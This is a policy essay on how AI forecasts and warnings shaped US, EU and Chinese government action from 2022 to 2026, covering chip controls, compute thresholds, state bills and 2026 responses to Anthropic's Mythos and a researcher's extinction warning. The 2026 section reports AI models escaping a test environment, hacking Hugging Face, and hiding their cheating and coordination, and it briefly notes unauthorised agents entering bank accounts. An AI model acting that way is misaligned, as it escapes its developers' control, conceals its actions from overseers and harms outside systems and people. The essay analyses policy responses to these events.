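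The forecast was better than the first rule officials based on it. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell outside the rule's limits. In 2023 the Commerce Department banned both and changed its measure to account for how much performance a chip delivers for its area. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the department had relied too heavily on individual chip specifications. Buchanan wishes the 2022 rule had used the later measure.

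ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law and economics think tank, treats timelines as central to the debate over these controls. If AI will transform military power within five years, delaying China for five years could justify a large loss in sales. If it will take 20 years, China has time to build its own chip industry, and American companies may lose the market permanently. Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the controls, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" in late 2024.

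Most of the controls survived the change of president in 2025, but Donald Trump treated them as negotiable. His administration first restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, then agreed in August to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. The Wire China links the August reversal to a loss of technical staff at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department.

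### A number in two laws

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to notify the government when training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies with models above that threshold must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

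Heim and Koessler calculate that one of Nvidia's A100 chips, running at full speed for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Roughly 10,000 of them would have to run for a year to reach the American threshold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds amounts to about 20 months of growth. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists estimates of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.5. The European threshold therefore covered models already on sale, while models that would reach the American one were perhaps six months away.

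The RAND Corporation, which Matheny had led since July 2022, helped to bring the idea into the American order. *Advanced Technology* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023) records that Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed the order. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz says the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations, and cites a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts. Cruz was attacking the order as a plan for censorship, so his account is hostile, but RAND's spokesperson agreed that it contributed, describing its role as giving initial recommendations.

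The European Commission had already proposed a bill in 2021 that regulated AI mainly by its use, such as in hiring or policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, but negotiators agreed on binding duties that December.

Governments that set a threshold for training compute act on the forecast that bigger models will be more capable, since models above the threshold receive official scrutiny. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an early filter because companies can estimate it before training begins and the threshold spares small developers who cannot afford enough chips to reach it. They do not think compute alone should decide which precautions a company must take.

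Their own figures show one weakness, since improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as five to 20 times more compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the American order left unclear whether later fine-tuning counted towards the limit, while the European rule probably includes it. Developers can also let a model do more calculation each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a capability that would normally require 10²⁶ training operations but might then require only 10²⁴, a tenth of even the European limit.

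Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run a reporting system based on compute, although the companies supplied the figures themselves. The European duties began to apply in August 2025.

### The public warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Elon Musk and hundreds of technologists signed it, but no leading company paused and no government forced one to. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI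 researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The extinction statement contained no request, and governments received it more warmly than the letter. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the three companies a few days before the statement appeared, and in June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement out in her annual address to the European Parliament. Company heads could sign the statement without changing their plans, and politicians could choose a response that suited them, whereas complying with the letter would have required large sacrifices from both.

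Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models, leading companies agreed to let governments test some models before release, and governments commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. None of these measures restricted what companies could build. Sunak had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate.

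### What Congress heard and did not pass

Members of Congress heard conflicting AI forecasts in 2023. At a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing that July, Representative Ro Khanna asked three witnesses about Elon Musk's view that AGI was five to six years away. Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI* reports that all three expected it to take longer. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute called a five-year timeline "aspirational", and Haniyeh Mahmoudian of the AI company DataRobot said the answer was "obviously not five years". Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the military, called the subject a distraction from using existing AI well.

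Musk's date has not yet arrived, so nobody can say who was right, though many forecasters have since moved their own dates closer to his. The members had little basis at the time for deciding whom to believe. Musk had companies to promote, and Wang had a product that the Pentagon could buy immediately. In Fox News's account, none of the three witnesses gave an alternative date.

At the Senate's AI Insight Forums that autumn, more than 150 experts spoke to senators and their staff. Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, tried to raise superintelligence at the second forum, but another speaker advised against discussing it there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. The organisers devoted a later forum to safeguarding against AI's risks, so they did not exclude the subject from the series.

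The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which ran the forums, published a 31-page "roadmap" in May 2024. The introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", but the senators' most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, a figure from the same commission that had recommended chip controls. On much of the rest, they encouraged committees to consider or develop legislation. They also noted that AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's remit, a problem that theories of limited attention would predict.

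The 2023–24 Congress did not require developers to test their most advanced AI models, pass protections specific to AI whistleblowers or set up the licensing agency that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for in May 2023. It did include AI provisions in its annual defence laws, so the Center for AI Policy's *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025) slightly overstates the failure when it concludes that all of that Congress's AI legislative efforts failed.

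Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that people in policy often treated AGI as science fiction or marketing, while scientists at the leading companies treated it as a serious goal (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). She said many of those scientists thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified at the same hearing that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about AGI, TechTarget reports.

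Unlike many people who warned about AI, Toner made detailed requests that did not depend on a particular forecast date. They included independent audits, whistleblower protection and a law to make the executive order's reporting requirements permanent. Cruz's letter that month quotes a RAND paper that made a similar recommendation because a new president could overturn the order. Congress passed no such law, and the reporting requirements ended when the order was revoked four months later.

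### California's veto

California's legislature went further than Congress. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have let the state sue them for serious violations. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, some because they feared it would drive developers away or restrict open models.

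Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, after heavy lobbying. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Compute thresholds do have this weakness, but it is also an argument for covering more models, which Newsom did not propose. He also stressed the state's AI industry.

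### The reversal of 2025

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, so the order's fate depended more on the election than on any new evidence about AI. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), from the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes a shift away from Biden's focus on oversight. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, which strengthened the case of people who thought safety rules would help China.

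In February 2025, governments met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. Vice President JD Vance told them he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The first full edition of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley had appeared only days before the summit and had little visible influence on its outcome.

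Policymakers could support the reversal and still take forecasts of AGI seriously. In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Toner had concluded from the same forecast that audits were needed, but the commission concluded that the United States should move faster. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control, commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one.

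A June 2025 hearing of the House committee on China showed both responses. Jack Clark of Anthropic said a "country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for tighter chip controls and more federal testing. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network described one race against China and another to superintelligence, which he considered an existential threat. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, said the main mistakes to avoid were weak export controls and overregulation, according to thezvi's account. Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members.

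That week the committee's two leaders introduced a bill to ban federal agencies from using Chinese AI, Transformer reported. One of them, Raja Krishnamoorthi, was still working on another bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. The ban was much easier to write, because nobody knew how a company could prove that an AGI met that requirement.

Congress also considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed this measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Many opponents were concerned about children, artists or states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence that senators had accepted warnings about AGI. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

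In the meantime, California had passed a milder law, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who give warnings. It has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of dangerous models. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the threshold was not Newsom's decisive objection to the earlier bill. An expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto recommended greater transparency, and Anthropic supported the new law. As the cost–loss rule predicts, the less costly precaution became law on the basis of the same disputed forecast.

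### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

"Situational Awareness" reached people close to power without going through a committee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay in June 2024, using growth in computing power to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). He estimated that training compute and the efficiency of AI methods were each growing about 3.2-fold a year. Together they would multiply effective compute by ten each year and by 10,000 in four years. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the American government would have to take charge of developing it. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, recommended the essay on social media that September.

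In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, Vance said he had read *AI 2027* and worried about some of the same things. Asked whether the government might pause AI development, he replied that China might not pause too. The scenario presents the race with China as a cause of disaster, so Vance had considered the forecast without accepting its advice. Neither work had led to any identifiable law or government order by the end of 2025. Evidence of who read them comes mostly from remarks like these, and officials who were unconvinced had little reason to mention reading them.

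### Which forecasts led to action

| Forecast or warning | Goal or institution it suited | Main government response | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power will decide who leads in AI | Rivalry with China; existing export-control law | US chip controls | Mostly in force, with exceptions for some Nvidia chips |
| Larger models may be dangerous | An EU bill already in progress; Biden's powers to require reports | Compute thresholds | Revoked in Washington, in force in the EU, adopted in California |
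| AI could cause human extinction | Britain's wish to lead on AI | Bletchley summit and testing institutes | Institutes renamed but still open |
| Companies should pause training | None | None | No pause |
| AGI may arrive within a few years | Used both for and against regulation | Hearings | No federal law on AGI |

Forecasts that fitted an existing goal led to stronger action, and the chip controls are the clearest example. They cost Nvidia, a powerful American company, sales in a huge market, while measures prompted by safety warnings mostly involved requests for information from companies or relied on their consent. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that under both presidents the government enabled American companies in a race to AGI. That description fits the purpose of the chip controls better than their effect on Nvidia, which fought them.

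Other explanations also fit the table. The computing-power forecast was based on years of measurements, and its supporters held government posts. They could also use a rule the first Trump administration had tested, which extended American export controls to goods made abroad. Congress did not fund an AGI project like the one the US-China commission wanted, so a suitable goal was not enough on its own. The EU kept its threshold without treating AI mainly as a contest with China.

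Officials who expected AGI soon did not have a detailed plan for it either. In a March 2025 interview excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Buchanan why people who expected AGI within two or three years had proposed so little apart from chip controls. Buchanan answered that someone could reasonably foresee the technology without a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, and that the administration had built institutions for its successors to use. Marcus argued in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein was far too certain that AGI was imminent. Even the officials who shared Klein's view, however, left office with testing still voluntary and a reporting rule that the next president could revoke on his own.

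## Case history: AI warnings and government action in 2026

Two warnings about AI put Congress and the White House under pressure in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and hacking 56 days after the Mythos announcement. Congress passed no law on the danger Coxon described in the 56 days between his post and the midterm elections.

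### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's own makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write working attacks and help people without expertise find flaws. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired on the day of the announcement, so the company withheld several details, and outsiders had to take many of its claims on trust.

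Financial officials reacted within days. By 10 April, Reuters had reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve head Jerome Powell had warned bank chiefs about the model. Japan set up a financial task force later that month.

Members of Congress were already connecting Mythos with much larger dangers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable on 16 April, where Republican Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

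On 13 May, Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model to the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors. Representative James Walkinshaw said the demonstration made clear that "we have entered a new era of cyber threats" (Nickel and Miller, 2026, *House Homeland gets live demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos model*). The same day, Republican Senator Jim Banks praised the administration's handling of Mythos and asked for a "focused and strategic approach" to AI's security risks (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*).

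Also that day, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the House sent the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, a letter with seven requests (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). These included a plan for handling a large number of newly discovered flaws and early access to advanced models for trusted defenders. They also asked for a way to detect sudden jumps in AI capabilities such as hacking, helping with biological and nuclear weapons, and automating AI research. The members argued that agencies must be able to respond "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", so they could sign without agreeing on a forecast.

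Work on the executive order probably began before the letter. According to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026), the White House was already considering an order, but internal disagreements and preparations for Trump's trip to China had delayed it. In late May Trump called off a signing ceremony, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order. He reportedly did so after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The earlier draft had asked companies to give the government access to some models up to 90 days before release. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, which suggests the length of early access was the main change.

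Trump signed the order on 2 June. As published in The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gives federal agencies instructions they have to follow:

- Within 30 days, the Department of Homeland Security must issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian government computers.
- Within 30 days, the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for flaws and their repair.
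- Within 60 days, several agencies must create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

AI companies have no such duties. The order invites them to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order does not require safety tests.

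The order also left out much of what the 35 members had asked for. It defines a model as "covered" based only on its hacking ability, so a model that could help design a dangerous virus or automate AI research would not qualify if it was poor at hacking. The members had also asked for contingency plans in case someone stole an advanced model, but the order does not require any.

In early August the government introduced its voluntary review of new models, but gave the details to only a handful of companies. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen AI safety advocates asked the White House to publish the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. Until the details are public, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is.

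### Coxon's warning

By September, AI companies had given new reasons for alarm. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Axios reports that more than a thousand AI agents took part in search of answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Anthropic reported a similar incident. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

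Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up shares in the company by leaving. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

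Coxon's sentence about the people building AI is mainly a claim about what they believe. Hubinger and Marks were well placed to confirm that the builders hold this belief, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because all three had worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments. The sentence also gives a date but no probability, and an official deciding whether to take a precaution needs to know whether "could" means 1 percent or 50 percent.

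Coxon explained the forecast as an extrapolation in an interview with a Florida television station, reported in WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). If AI systems kept acting independently while becoming more capable, they could attack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons that might cause extinction. The Hugging Face attack supports the first step of this argument, because the models acted against their developer's wishes. It is much weaker evidence about whether future models would try to kill people or be able to.

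On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow the improvement of their models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed within hours. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday. This quick agreement among company heads resembles the cascades of warnings in Caviola and colleagues' simulation. Some company heads had said similar things in 2023, so they may have agreed in September more because speaking had become safer than because they had changed their minds.

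### What members of Congress proposed

Dozens of members called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Solender described lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage, but several specific proposals were already circulating:

- **A pause and a ban.** Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar wanted their planned ban on superintelligence to come with a pause on advanced AI. Sanders had announced the bill five days before Coxon's post, so the warning gave it publicity but did not inspire it.
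- **A "kill switch".** Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.
- **A select committee.** Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee devoted to AI. In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster led a similar push for a committee with the power to demand documents and testimony.
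- **A duty of care.** Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bill that would make AI companies show they were taking reasonable precautions.

A kill switch is useful only if someone notices that a system needs to be switched off. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide what they were doing, so the bill's effect would also depend on monitoring. The bill would still require much less of companies than a pause, because they could continue to develop and sell AI.

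AI doesn't fit within any one committee's remit, a problem that the Senate's 2024 working group had noticed and that the proposed committee could solve. Some members privately objected that it would take subjects away from existing committees. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if his party won the majority. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, a later proposal from the think tank Center for American Progress, recommends a committee of both chambers to address the danger of AI carrying out AI research.

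The Senate negotiations came closest to producing a law. Sources told reporters that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, though Klobuchar spoke more generally of "guardrails" in her public statement. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week. The draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

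The override made the bill harder for safety campaigners to support. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups demanded compulsory standards and independent audits, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Governor Gavin Newsom had just signed two California laws of the kind they wanted to protect. Under one, independent organisations would assess new frontier models, and the other would create a register of AI auditors by 2029. The legislative session that produced these laws was ending when Coxon resigned, so they are unlikely to have been a response to the warning.

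OpenAI supported the Senate talks and emailed congressional offices to ask for a safety law. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were more sceptical. They feared that the resulting bill would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Representative Greg Landsman had called the issue "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted regulation, but companies and campaigners who all want a law can still prefer no bill to one they dislike. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

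Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also asked for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack as part of a planned Senate investigation. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that House members of both parties asked their leaders for immediate legislation because of the same attack.

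### The leaders and the doubters

When Coxon resigned, the House had only four sitting days left before the elections on 3 November. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres, but gave no sign of a wider effort to regulate AI. In an interview on 13 September, he argued that rushing into an emergency session would cause the United States to lose the race with China. Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

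eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes divisions within both parties as well as between them. Luna disagreed with the Speaker, and Sanders wanted far more than Democrats who favoured safety reviews or compulsory reporting. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber. A party that expects to gain power has a reason to wait for a bill it can write itself.

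Some members thought Coxon was wrong. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is a reasonable default for someone who hears many alarming predictions, most of which do not come true. But listeners who apply it regardless of the evidence will also dismiss the rare warner who is right.

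The same lawmaker supported a select committee because other people could then do the work of learning about AI. A measure can win support from someone who rejects the forecast behind it, as with the small change to a directive that one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill-switch bill, likewise wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate and prudent policymaking.

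The objection that talk of extinction is advertising is weak in the case of Coxon, who gave up shares to speak, but more plausible for companies. At the end of September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies also have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence either that Anthropic was advertising or that the danger is likely.

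### From the White House accord to December

On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading technology companies and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

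The companies also promised to work to prevent their AI tools from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, senior people in companies, like those in governments, can fail to act on the warnings they receive.

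Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. Counts of how often officials mention superintelligence will now be misleading, since the term also covers ordinary chatbots.

On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force's members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

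Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation on 7 October. The principles include catastrophic risks among the harms to address (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026) and give the government a role in testing models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). A week later, Cantwell and Republican senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to adopt compulsory standards and independent testing (Derek Johnson, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, CyberScoop, 2026).

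On 17 November the two senators wrote to Clayton's task force about hacking. In their letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), they cited serious flaws that AI had found in the PHP software used by millions of websites, and unauthorised AI agents that had entered bank customers' accounts. They warned that testing and installing fixes can take weeks or months. Seven months after Mythos, the coordination problem that the 35 House members had described evidently remained unsolved.

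Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Clayton for two formal intelligence assessments, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). One would examine whether the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system. The other would examine how well China's president, Xi Jinping, and the Chinese Communist Party understood catastrophic risks from AI. Khanna could not compel the assessments because he was a member of the minority party.

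Khanna had also asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American companies in slowing development. None replied by the 22 September deadline. The next day, the China committee held a hearing on whether the United States and China could make a binding agreement that each could verify. Such an agreement would address the Speaker's objection that regulation means losing to China, but only if inspectors could detect cheating.

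A November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, provides some public evidence on Khanna's second question. It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows that such warnings are acceptable within the party, but it does not show that Xi shares them or would accept limits on Chinese companies.

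Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of an agreement that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), and the reported agreement does not commit either country to any particular test, limit or inspection.

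On 2 December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Derek Johnson, 2026). They were responding to hacks that AI models had carried out during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

| Type of response | After Mythos | After Coxon's warning |
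|---|---|---|
| Statements | Members' and officials' warnings about hacking | Calls for urgent action; Trump and Xi's remarks on guardrails and human control |
| Requests and proposals | Letter from 35 House members | Pause, kill switch, select committee and Senate safety bill; Khanna's two requests |
| Voluntary measures | Early government access to models; August review | White House accord |
| Binding on federal agencies | Cyber-defence directives, clearinghouse and classified tests | New official name for AI |
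| Binding on AI companies | None from the federal government | None from the federal government |

### Why the responses differed

The two federal responses differed less than the dates of the executive orders suggest, because neither put a new legal duty on AI companies. The main difference is that Trump ordered agencies to prepare for AI-enabled hacking but gave them no comparable orders on extinction or loss of control.

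One explanation is that policymakers act more readily on dangers they can see demonstrated. Members of Congress could watch Mythos work, but the risk of extinction can't be demonstrated in the same way. The June order supports this explanation. It covered only hacking, the ability that Anthropic had demonstrated, although the 35 House members had mentioned biological weapons and automated AI research. The companies' promise after Coxon's warning not to hack other systems also addressed something that had already happened.

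Proof of a danger does not explain how strongly officials responded to it. The Hugging Face attack showed publicly that a leading company had temporarily lost control of its own models, yet it led to letters, an investigation and a voluntary accord. Much of the early evidence about Mythos, by contrast, was Anthropic's own account of flaws it could not yet reveal. A demonstration seems to influence which danger officials address more than how firmly they act.

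The first response may have included binding orders because **an agency was already in charge**. The Department of Homeland Security already had the power to direct civilian agencies to protect their computers, and the National Security Agency had hacking specialists. No agency had similar powers over an AI company that was losing control of a model. The American effort to replace encryption before quantum computers can break it fits this explanation, because specialist agencies acted without any demonstration of the danger.

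But the government's cybersecurity agencies were poorly prepared for Mythos. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported a week after the announcement that funding cuts and political battles had complicated the government's response. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that handles civilian cyber defence, reportedly had no access to the model in April. Senate Democrats complained in a published letter that the department had suspended funding for a centre that shares threat information with state and local governments. The government's response therefore seems to have depended more on existing legal powers than on a well-prepared agency.

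**The calendar** made a new law before the election unlikely, since four sitting days left little time for committees, amendments and votes in both chambers. But it is only a partial explanation, because the Speaker still made time for a bill on data centres, and the president could act without Congress. Trump signed an AI order three weeks after Coxon's post, but used it to rename the technology. Congress had also passed no frontier AI safety law in the five months after the Mythos announcement, when it had much more time.

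Party mattered more in September than in May. Slightly more Republicans than Democrats signed the Mythos letter, while most of the members who called for action after Coxon's post were Democrats. But Republicans also sponsored the kill-switch bill, opened an investigation and negotiated in the Senate. Republican leaders controlled which bills reached the House floor, so they could stop legislation that members of both parties wanted. Party cannot explain why agencies got new duties after only one of the warnings, because the same president rejected compulsory rules in both cases.

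**Distrust of the messenger** fits poorly with the order of events. The White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, and Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's movement, but the administration still acted on the company's warning. Officials who doubted Anthropic could ask for a demonstration or have their own specialists test the model. They could not test Coxon's forecast in that way, so they had to decide how far to trust Coxon, and some were distrustful because of the prediction itself.

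Another difference was that agencies could search for flaws without slowing AI development, and the same models that threatened computer systems could help protect them. ThaiCERT's *U.S. Congress Accelerates Review of “Mythos” AI Model* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, presents the Mythos briefing partly as an effort to use AI for defence. A pause would have offered companies no such benefit and would have conflicted with Trump's aim of beating China. Executives had already objected to the May draft of a voluntary order.

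Cost is a weaker reason for refusing smaller precautions than for refusing a pause. A kill switch or a government plan for responding to a loss of control of an AI system would cost far less, but Trump's June order included neither, and Congress had passed no law requiring either by early December.
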